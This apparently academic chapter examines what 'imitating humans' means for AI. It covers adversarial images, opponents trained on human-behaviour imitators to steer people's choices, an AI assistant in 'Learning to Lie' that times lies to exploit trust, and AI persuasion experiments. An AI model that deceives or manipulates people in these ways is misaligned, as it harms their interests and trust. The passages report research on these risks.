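Some adversarial images are patterns or coloured noise, not altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. They are the visual counterpart of the nonsense strings that produce a chosen sentence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the network's label. Participants saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. In another version, which showed all 48 labels with the question "What is this?", 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. For eight pictures that resemble television static, 81% of participants matched pictures to labels better than chance.

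One objection is that the forced choice creates the agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first examine how the earlier study measured agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing would match the network about once, so the study counted two matches as better than chance. By that measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. The average rate of agreement was only about 10%, against 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the pictures.

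Dujmović and colleagues then changed the lists, giving people the network's label and three others for each of ten patterns. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fitted the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one pattern that the network labels a volcano contains a bright orange curve, and the other labels that fitted it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had a thousand labels to choose from and was over 99% confident in its choice.

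The objection is largely right, since changing the list removed most of the agreement. But the list alone did not create the agreement, because people who saw no connection between pattern and label would have scored 25% with the random labels too. Many of the patterns share a colour or shape with the object the network names, and this faint resemblance is enough for people to pick the network's label when no other label on the list fits well. Dujmović and colleagues made static-like pictures that lack even this resemblance, and people matched the network's labels to them only at the rate of chance.

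Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't have named the objects without some idea of the options. They compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. The network and most of their participants had to choose a label, so their answers couldn't show that difference. Christiano suggests that the imagined user should reply in exactly the AI's format. This makes the comparison fair, but here it likewise rules out the most natural human answer, "coloured static".

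### One picture, three answers

Elsayed and colleagues used a picture of a spider that had been altered so that the networks would see a snake. When people saw it for a fraction of a second and had to choose between "spider" and "snake", they frequently answered "snake". Someone who can study the picture and answer freely will presumably say "spider", perhaps adding that it looks smudged. If the only options are "broccoli" and "cabbage", they will have to name a vegetable. Nobody seems to have tried the vegetable options with the spider, but such a trial would have the same form as the one with the aeroplane.

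All three are answers a human would give to this picture. If c denotes the response conditions and P_c(a|x) is the probability that a person gives answer a to input x under those conditions, then the imitation target is a family of functions, one for each c. The choice of c rarely matters for a clear photograph, because almost any conditions that offer the right label lead to the same answer. It matters much more for altered images, and an attacker can search for inputs where it matters most.

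A classifier that receives only the pixels cannot match two of these functions on images where they differ. Suppose that people call the spider a snake 40% of the time after a glimpse and 2% of the time after a long look, and that the human record contains equal numbers of unlabeled answers from each condition. The imitator then gets the best logarithmic score by answering "snake" 21% of the time, which is wrong for both conditions. Developers could record the conditions and include them in the input, but they would still have to decide which conditions to specify when the system is in use.

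Unless someone states the conditions in advance, defenders of the input-by-input ceiling could also excuse almost any label by finding conditions under which people would give it. They could excuse "snake" as the answer people give after a quick glance, and "broccoli" as the answer people give on a badly designed questionnaire.

### The case for careful viewing

"What a human would say" could be taken to mean what a careful person would say with plenty of time and a free choice of words. When people disagree about a picture, they look again and trust the second look more. This standard works well for most of the images above, since people who labelled the subtly altered pictures without time pressure made few errors, but it works less well for stronger alterations. In an untimed test with pictures of cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9%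 when the added pattern was upside down.

"Careful" also needs a definition. In the test with television static, people matched the network's labels more often with practice. People also differ from each other, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images near the borders between categories, such as a digit between a 3 and a 7, to bring out those differences.

Much of the recorded human behavior comes from people in a hurry, which is a bigger difficulty. A driver sees a road sign for a moment and acts on it. A system trained to imitate drivers is trained to reproduce those quick responses, even if someone could study a photograph of the sign for much longer. Developers who want careful responses would have to collect them separately, and a system trained on those would no longer be imitating drivers.

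The main reason to prefer careful viewers is that they are more often right about what was in front of the camera. That is a good reason, but it makes accuracy the standard and treats people's answers as evidence of what is accurate. If an alteration misled even careful people, we would want the classifier to disagree with them. Careful viewing is still a sensible convention for a human-level ceiling, because it gives a stable answer for most pictures. Reaching the ceiling then means that the system does what a careful person would do, and training on hurried people's responses gives little support for that claim.

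## Human choices steered by a trained opponent

People's responses to altered images can depend on how long they look and which answers they are offered. Simple computer games mostly avoid this problem because every player sees the same screen and has the same buttons. The software logs each choice, so there is a definite human response, and researchers can check it by asking more people to play. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three such games to test whether a program could learn to steer people by practising on a model that imitates them.

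### Practising on a copy

The method starts with records of people playing a version of each game in which nobody tries to steer them. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far, to predict each player's next choice. They trained it with the logarithmic score, so it is an ordinary imitator, though a tiny one, with at most ten units holding the summary.

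They then froze the imitator and trained a second network, the opponent, to play against it. The opponent controls part of what a player sees or wins. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favour the moves that earn it the most points. The opponent earned points when the imitator did what the researchers wanted.

Finally, the researchers recruited new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play against the opponent. In two of the games, the imitator kept running in the background. It updated its summary as the person played but made no choices itself, and the opponent used that summary to choose its next move.

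Dezfouli and colleagues call it unfeasible to train the opponent on people from the start, because people respond slowly and the training takes a very large number of games.

### Three games

In the reward game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times. A smiling face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the opponent decides which squares carry a reward. It tries to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The opponent must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't give the target more rewards than the other square. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, devised this game and its constraint for a public competition.

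The imitator learned from the games of 484 people, and 157 others then played against the opponent. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have the same number of rewards. The imitator chose it 76.4% of the time.

The opponent did this by keeping players from seeing most of the rewards on the other square. In simulated games, it rewarded the target heavily at first. Once the player had settled on the target, the opponent placed rewards on the other square and rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later. Some simulated players tended to go back to the target after one unsuccessful try at the other square, so the opponent put a reward there just after they left.

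The go/no-go game tests self-control. A player sees 350 shapes, presses the space bar for the common kind (90% of them) and does nothing for the rare kind. The opponent is trained to cause as many errors as possible, but it can change only the order of the shapes, and in this game it receives no information about how the player is doing. The imitator learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who saw the opponent's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among those who saw a random order. The opponent placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people in the record had made more mistakes, but it spread them out. Both groups exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly attentive players.

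The trust game has ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and gives any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters triple that part, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. People played the investor and the opponent played the trustee. The imitator learned from 232 people whose trustee made random repayments.

One opponent, trained to earn as much as possible, earned significantly more against 209 new people than the random trustee had. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. Another opponent was trained to make the two players' total earnings equal, and was tested on 155 people. If someone invests 10 units, for example, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each of them with 20. This opponent left a smaller gap between the players than the random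 trustee or the first opponent did, so the same method can also steer people towards a fair outcome.

### What a faithful imitator inherits

In these games, the input is the history h of everything that has happened so far, and the response is the next choice a. P(a|h) is the probability that a person with that history makes choice a, and R(m|h) is the probability that the opponent makes move m. The probability of a whole game is the product of P(a|h) · R(m|h) over all its steps. If the imitator's probabilities Q(a|h) equal P(a|h) for every history, replacing the person with the imitator leaves that product unchanged. Any opponent therefore does as well on average against the imitator as against people.

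Slightly imperfect imitation changes this result only a little. Suppose Q is off by at most 0.1 percentage points after any history. Errors can accumulate, because a different choice leads to a different history, but by the t-th choice they add up to at most 0.1 × t points. Averaged over 100 choices, the imitator's share of target choices differs from people's by at most about 5 points.

An imitator that invested money as people do would therefore trust the selfish trustee as much as people do, just as a perfect imitator of a con artist's victim would send the con artist money. It would meet the input-by-input ceiling even though someone else determined much of what it did.

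The experiments tested the opposite direction, whether an opponent trained against the imitator would also steer people, and the result was harder to predict. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, and the imitator was trained on 484 games. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an opponent may push the imitator into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions are poor. They kept the network small partly for this reason. In the reward game, the opponent moved the imitator 26.4 points above an even split and moved people 20 points, so about three quarters of the effect carried over. The researchers suggest that the effect was smaller on people because the two groups of people may have differed. Another likely reason is that they selected the opponent for its success against the imitator, which favours an opponent that exploits the imitator's errors as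 well as the habits it shares with people.

A good imitator of people is useful to anyone who wants to steer people, because an opponent steers less well when it was trained on the wrong model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another opponent against Q-learning, a simple formula for learning from rewards. It steered the Q-learning program to the target 73.4% of the time, but the imitator of people only 58.1% of the time. The opponent trained on the imitator reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. Dan and Loewenstein had found much the same in simulations, where a schedule of rewards that adapts to the player's choices reached 70% if its designers had the right model of the player and 52% if they had the wrong one.

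### How much harm the steering did

The participants had little reason to be careful. They received 40 cents for taking part, plus one cent for each reward they earned in the reward game or unit of money they earned in the trust game. A player steered into always choosing the same square in the reward game would collect exactly 25 rewards, which is also the average for someone who chooses by flipping a coin.

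The winning entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition gives better evidence of how much steering costs players. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote its rule by hand, on the theory that people like regularity. The rule rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time and earned about 25 rewards each. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The steering may therefore have cost people three or four cents, although players who explore more might earn more for other reasons.

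The rule did about as well as the trained opponent in the same game, with the same number of choices and the same pay. So someone with a good theory of how people behave can find a human weakness without building a copy of anyone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether players liked the regularity itself or something that came with it, such as a feeling of control.

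All of these effects are partial. People still chose the other square 30% of the time, and the opponent in the go/no-go game caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials. Players with more money at stake might pay closer attention, and players who met the same opponent many times might work out what it was doing. But the opponent was also limited to placing a reward, reordering some shapes or returning some money, and it couldn't lie, flatter or argue. The experiments show that an attack can carry over from an imitator to people, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be when the stakes are high or the opponent can talk.

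### An assistant that lies when it pays

In more recent work, the opponent has slightly more freedom. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the team members saw everyone's answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points that had gone to whoever was right, so teams did better when they knew whom to trust.

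The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds, then began to attack the team. For 13 of the teams, it used a small neural network trained to predict how people would assign their points. The assistant planned five rounds ahead, weighing the damage a lie would do now against the trust it would lose. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team member with the best record so far. These 13 teams scored significantly less than before the attack. For the other 12 teams, the assistant used a simpler psychological model of trust, and the drop in their scores was not statistically significant. A later version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model predicted people's trust nearly as well as the network.

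The people in this experiment noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but by then it had already done the damage. The study had no comparison group whose assistant gave as many wrong answers at random times, so some of that damage may have come from the number of wrong answers rather than their timing. The attack also depends on everyone learning the right answer after each round, which Musaffar and colleagues note is rare outside trivia games.

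The researchers also gave the records of these games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. The models did about as well as people overall, and their scores also fell significantly under attack. The two that reason step by step before answering lost the most, partly because they had scored higher than the others before the attack. The assistant had planned its lies around people's trust and never adapted them to the models, so the models appear to share a human weakness. This is weak evidence that they picked it up by imitating people, because anyone who relies on past performance would lose points when a reliable source begins to lie. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tests language models more directly, by having them play the reward game and the trust game under adversarial conditions.

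### Searching a copy for weaknesses

A perfect imitator with a person's weaknesses can be more dangerous than employing that person, because an attacker can practise on the imitator. To choose an opponent for the reward game, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 training settings at nine stages of training. They ran 2,000 simulated games for each combination, or 324,000 in total, not counting the training itself. At about 65 cents a game, the same number of games with people would have cost roughly $210,000.

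People also remember earlier games, so someone who has lost money to a selfish trustee will probably start the next one more cautiously. An attacker therefore gets only one first game with each person, but can reset an imitator to the same state every time and try slightly different openings to see which works better.

This matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose one sequence in 100,000 makes a player do something harmful. An attacker trying sequences at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one in a hundred attempts on a person, and about a 99.995% chance in a million attempts on a copy (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000,000). A trained opponent should need far fewer attempts, because it learns from the ones that nearly work. Once it succeeds, the same sequence will work on every identical copy of the imitator. People differ, and some of those who faced the hand-written rule hardly leaned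 towards the target.

Developers can make the search harder by limiting how often anyone may query the imitator and by keeping its internal state secret. Secrecy alone is not enough, because although the opponent had access to that state in the reward and trust games, in the go/no-go game it learned only from samples of the imitator's choices. Limits on queries also fail if attackers can build a similar imitator, as Dezfouli and colleagues did for the reward game with public data.

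Developers can also run the search themselves and train the imitator to resist the inputs they find. That would probably make the imitator safer, but it would then respond to those inputs differently from people. The developers would therefore give up the input-by-input ceiling on just those inputs where the ceiling does harm.

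## Messages more persuasive than people can write

Unlike the opponents in those computer games, a chatbot can argue, flatter and lie. If some chatbots argue better than any person can, the human record contains no message as persuasive as their best ones, and no human response to such a message. It is then not obvious which response would count as imitating a person.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

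*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuading AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to rely on information.

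| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
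| AI | six models | Written instructions | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. All groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

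In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The paper is a preprint, and its figures have changed once. The gap between the AI and the canvassers was 10.8 pence in the first version, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*, and is 14.7 pence in the current one.

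Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI's individual messages may not be beyond human ability. Given an afternoon, a debater could presumably write 300 words packed with facts, but the experiment didn't let anyone paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The human record has no conversation in which someone answers every objection with such an essay within a second.

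An imitator's speed poses a problem for the ability ceiling. Suppose one writes exactly as well as a champion debater but can write in one second a reply that would take her half an hour. None of its messages takes more skill than she has, but it may well out-persuade her in a live conversation, where she can't spend half an hour on each reply.

### How far the result extends

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). One of the studies, however, had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.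 Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gives a fast writer no advantage, so the small average difference fits the explanation from speed. The format of the conversation had no significant effect on its own, but an analysis of only twelve comparisons could easily have missed one.

*This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Raters judged who had debated better, which doesn't show whether the debates changed their own opinions.

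The participants in Hackenburg's experiments were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the persuaders they talked to. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

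Other work suggests that AI can steer purchases as well as opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose one of five books. Depending on the version of the task, 22% to 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### Wei Dai's argument about human values

Years before these experiments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued that human values, like image classifiers, may fail on inputs that are unfamiliar or designed to fool them. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to be more reliable than classifiers outside that range. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs and badly everywhere around it.

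One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people can't rely on their instincts to decide whether they may switch it off, or whether it matters if they save the game first but never intend to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving the game running when in doubt could waste resources that might do more good in other uses.

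Dai argues that even a well-meant AI could expose people to such inputs. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or invent entertainment that they can't resist. When it tries to find out what they like most, it may in effect be searching for inputs on which their values fail. If they ask it for moral arguments, it may sincerely produce some that are wrong but extremely convincing.

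He also worries about deliberate manipulation. An attacker can easily check whether the target has started to behave as intended, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by practice. Defence is harder because manipulation is difficult to distinguish from useful information, according to a summary of his argument in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research.

Rohin Shah, who wrote that summary, agreed that the problem was real but thought the analogy with classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is odd. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it learned from. Dai replied that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other, but that both can be wrong in the same direction. He thought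 this check protects people from each other much of the time, with cults among the exceptions, but would probably fail against a much more capable manipulator.

The persuasion experiments contain some support for both sides. The AI persuaded people with claims and arguments, which people should be able to assess by explicit reasoning, yet people were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But most of the effect disappeared within months, as one would expect if people recover their judgement, though they may have forgotten the conversation.

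The experiment in which altered pictures made people see a different animal is further evidence that people have weak spots. A comment under *ironing out the squiggles*, an online post, cites it and suggests that human values may already have similar weaknesses. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because misidentifying an animal is very different from being wrong about what matters.

Another commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be wrong. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people, but a person's values seem to have no such standard to meet. Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value caused by a cosmic ray striking someone's brain deserves less weight than one with a deep justification, and a random reaction to an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. This is plausible, but it relies on philosophical judgement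 about which values deserve weight. A record of what people do doesn't contain that judgement in a form that would lead an imitator to apply it.

### Before, after and on reflection

Suppose Maria, the treasurer of a small charity, receives a brilliantly written message asking her to give the charity's £40,000 reserve to another organisation's emergency appeal. She would have refused a bare request, but after reading the message she transfers the whole reserve. A month later, after checking the claims and talking to her trustees, she concludes that the need was real but the urgency was invented, and that she should have given £2,000.

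Refusing, sending £2,000 and sending £40,000 could each count as "what Maria would do". With the altered pictures, the answer depended on conditions an experimenter could set, such as viewing time. Here the message changes Maria herself, so the designer of an imitator must also decide which version of her to imitate.

Maria as she was before the message is very hard to manipulate, because she never sees its arguments. For the same reason, an imitator of her can't learn anything from what it reads. If the message had truthfully warned that the charity's own roof was about to collapse, the imitator would still refuse to release the money. The designer must also separate the request from the argument, which is often impossible because a sentence such as "your roof is about to collapse" is both.

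Imitating Maria as she is just after reading the message is simplest for the designer, who only needs to show people messages and record what they do. Ordinary training data also mostly record how people act at this point. But the imitator then sends the £40,000, as Maria does. For messages more persuasive than any in the data, the designer must either rely on the imitator's prediction of her response or measure responses by showing the messages to real people, which could harm them.

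The answer Maria would give on reflection is probably the one she would endorse, but it takes a lot of work to collect. The designer also has to decide how long she reflects, with whom and with what information. Her reflection starts after the message has affected her, and if she spends the month rereading it and corresponding with its author, she may end up more convinced than before.

Dai suggested learning from idealised people, who think in safe and familiar surroundings, protected from manipulation. Shah replied that he would often trust real people who face the consequences more than idealised people judging from far away. Another commenter distrusted reflection and saw gut feeling as the safeguard. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, yet still feel that this is wrong. If this commenter is right, a designer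 who chooses Maria's judgement after reflection may get a worse answer than one who chooses her first reaction.

The follow-up to the persuasion experiments gives a rough idea of how far such answers can diverge. Someone who starts at 50 out of 100 and moves by the average amount would be at about 63 right after talking to the AI and at about 52 some months later. The last figure is at best a stand-in for the person's view after reflection, since nobody asked the participants to think the matter over. Still, the designer of an imitator that has to report this person's view must choose which of the three numbers it should give.

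### Persuasion and manipulation

A designer might hope to avoid this choice by imitating people's responses to honest persuasion and leaving out their responses to manipulation. Roughly, honest persuasion changes someone's mind by giving them good reasons, while manipulation works just as well when the reasons are bad. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a trial is persuading. A salesman who invents a rival buyer for a house is manipulating, because the trick would work just as well if the house were worthless.

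The AI's messages were mixed by this test. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so part of the effect would probably have survived if more claims had been false. In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people. The Decoder reports that the most persuasive models were less accurate, and that 62% of GPT-4o's statements were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet many of the claims were true, and some people presumably changed their minds for good reasons.

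The training score can't separate honest persuasion from manipulation. Suppose the record contains one treasurer who released money after an honest appeal and another who did so after a fraudulent one. In both cases the data consist of a message and a payment, and the imitator scores well by giving the payment a high probability. Someone has to label the second case as manipulation to exclude it, and that label depends on whether the claims were true and whether the treasurer had a fair chance to check them, neither of which can be determined from the payment.

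The Alignment Newsletter, in discussing work by Stuart Armstrong, explains a related result that if a person may be irrational, it is impossible to infer what they want from what they do without further assumptions. Maria's payment could mean that she wanted to fund the appeal and acted sensibly, but it is equally consistent with her wanting to protect the reserve and making a mistake.

The human record contains many examples of manipulation, including court judgments, complaints from victims and guides to spotting scams. An imitator could learn from these to predict, perhaps quite accurately, when people would call a message manipulative. But it would then have two predictions, that Maria will pay and that observers will say she was tricked. It may be sensible to let the second prediction override the first, but the designer has to add that rule. The designer also has to choose the observers,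 who will disagree about cases such as a chatbot that talks shoppers into buying sponsored books.

### What an average shift says about the worst case

An average shift of 13 points is far from control over anyone. Everybody could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a lot. If nobody moved away from the AI's position, at most 26% of people could have moved by 50 points or more, since 0.26 × 50 = 13, and the true share could be zero. The donation experiment involved only £1, so people's responses to it are little evidence of whether a treasurer would give away a reserve.

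The largest effect on any person must be at least as large as the average effect, but the average sets no useful upper limit on it. The AIs in these experiments followed general instructions, and nobody searched for the message that would work best on a particular person. We can't infer from these results how persuasive an attacker could be after practising on a good copy of that person.

Cult leaders, politicians and salespeople each win over some people completely, though different ones. A system that had mastered all their methods and knew which to use on whom might therefore win over most people without inventing anything new, which is one argument for expecting much stronger effects. But human persuaders probably owe some of their success to luck, timing and long acquaintance, which a message can't supply.

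*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online post, recounts a dispute about this. The author's friend argued that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks, and that society pushes back. The author replied that if powerful historical figures could do it, so could a superintelligent AI. The friend's point is a good reason to doubt that one message could keep working on people indefinitely, since victims talk and newspapers print warnings. It is much less reassuring about imitators, which are software and don't adapt once their developers stop updating them.

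## Inputs too large for a person to take in

If you read someone a list of twenty random digits and ask them to repeat it, they will probably get the first few right and then guess or give up. Anyone can measure this response. An imitator that repeats all twenty digits does better than a person would, so it is not an accurate imitation. Other inputs are so long that nobody could reach the end of them, and it is much harder to say what an imitator should do with those.

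### Recalling 256 digits

Centaur is one of the largest attempts to imitate people in psychology experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They added 0.15% more parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained only the new ones on these transcripts. They used the logarithmic score and counted only the words that recorded a person's response.

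Centaur was tested on the choices of a tenth of the participants, who had been set aside for this purpose. Its average score was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 nats means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also shared some human failings. In one study, people could predict the choices of other people but struggled to predict those of an artificial agent. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the people and 35% of the time about the agent.

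Centaur's training data included a test of digit span, the longest list of digits someone can repeat, which is about seven for most people. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task. Peters (2025), summarising their memory tests in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, reports that Centaur repeated lists of up to 64 digits perfectly and that it recalled either all of a list or none of it, whereas people forget parts. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, gives a higher figure of up to 256 digits and reports that Bowers's team could get the model to respond in a millisecond.

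Centaur could do well on the original task and still have an inhuman memory, because psychologists rarely ask ordinary people to repeat 64 digits, so such lists barely affect its average score. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports digit-span scores of about 0.6 nats for some smaller successors to Centaur, but those scores don't show what the successors would do with 64 digits either. A psychologist who saw the record of people failing on shorter lists would infer that they do even worse on longer ones, but Centaur did not extend the pattern that way. A language model can access every digit in its input whenever it writes the next one, so it can easily copy lists that are too long for people to repeat.

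Peters adds that the critics had also told Centaur to have a perfect memory. Even if Centaur was playing the part it had been given, a person who is told to have a perfect memory still forgets the list, so a good imitator of that person would forget it too.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions more drastically, replacing them in four experiments with an order to choose J every time. Centaur predicted people's original choices less well, but still better than the specialised models did in all four experiments. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues and doesn't understand instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the transcripts still contained each participant's earlier choices. Anyone who reads that a participant was told to press J, and then sees them repeatedly press I, will reasonably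 expect them to keep ignoring the order.

The best answer to the critics is in Binz and colleagues' own paper, where they tested Centaur on experiments missing from its training data. Centaur predicted people's choices well in a game it had been trained on, retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships, in a game with three options (the training data had games with two options and with more than three), and in logic puzzles, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Those tests changed the story, structure or subject of an experiment, while the digit test changed its size, so both sets of results can be right. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), another critical comment, notes that the preprint presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition and that the published version claims less.

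### Getting a model to forget

Ordinary chat models can also handle long lists easily. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that most of the models it tested could repeat more than 50 digits in order and 11 to 20 in reverse. People can repeat about five in reverse.

Because these models have had much training beyond imitation, a fairer test would ask them to act like people. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, giving ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the digit test, people repeated 6.88 digits on average and every model repeated twenty. Telling the models to simulate a human participant didn't change their results on this test. Reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few. The newest models seemed no better at imitating human memory than the older ones.

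Taking the list away did make the models' scores much more like people's. Wang and colleagues had each model write notes into a store with four slots, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind, and then answer from the notes alone. The models still didn't always forget the same things people did. So someone who already knew roughly what the human limit was had to impose it on the model.

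The mismatch sometimes favours people. In *CogBattery* (2026), models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists, compared with 33% for people. But models correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, compared with 96% for people. Someone who had checked only the reversed lists might have concluded that these models were safely below human ability.

Repeating 256 digits clearly exceeds the input-by-input ceiling if the target is an ordinary person who hears the list once. It may not exceed the ability ceiling, because a few people have trained themselves to remember lists many times longer than normal, and anyone with a pencil can copy out 256 digits. Developers who want an ordinary person's response could collect it, as they could for gibberish. This should work for any input a person can sit through.

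### Sums that nobody could hear to the end

Reading aloud two numbers of two billion digits each would take about 127 years at one digit per second, so nobody could live long enough to hear the whole question. As with a billion-page document, people could respond only to a fragment. A developer who wants the imitator to use the whole input therefore needs a different target, which no experiment could supply.

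Saul Kripke discussed sums like this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His subject was meaning. He presented an argument he found in Wittgenstein's work without endorsing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. It starts with a sceptic who asks how you know that the answer to 68 + 57 is 125. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57 before. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the example that made the argument famous, an invented function called quus:

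x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Quus is a function that gives the same answer as plus for numbers no larger than those you have already added, and 5 for anything larger. Every sum you have done therefore fits quus as well as it fits plus. If you meant quus by "+" all along, you should answer 5 when you are now given larger numbers. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

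The obvious reply is that you were disposed to say 125, and would have said it if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year. The same appeal to dispositions gives the unrecorded nine-digit sum a target, and it answers Verheggen's version of quus.

Kripke answers that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too large for anyone to grasp, so nobody is disposed to give an answer about them. The sceptic can then raise the threshold and define a new quus that gives the same answer as plus unless one of the numbers has at least two billion digits, in which case it gives 5. Everything you have ever said, and everything you would say if asked, fits both functions. Yet the rule for addition is supposed to cover any two numbers, however large.

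One can accept this step without becoming a sceptic about meaning, and it is the only step that matters for imitation. A finite record fits both plus and a suitably chosen quus. For ordinary sums, developers can address this by asking more people, but that would not help with the two-billion-digit sum because no one could take it in.

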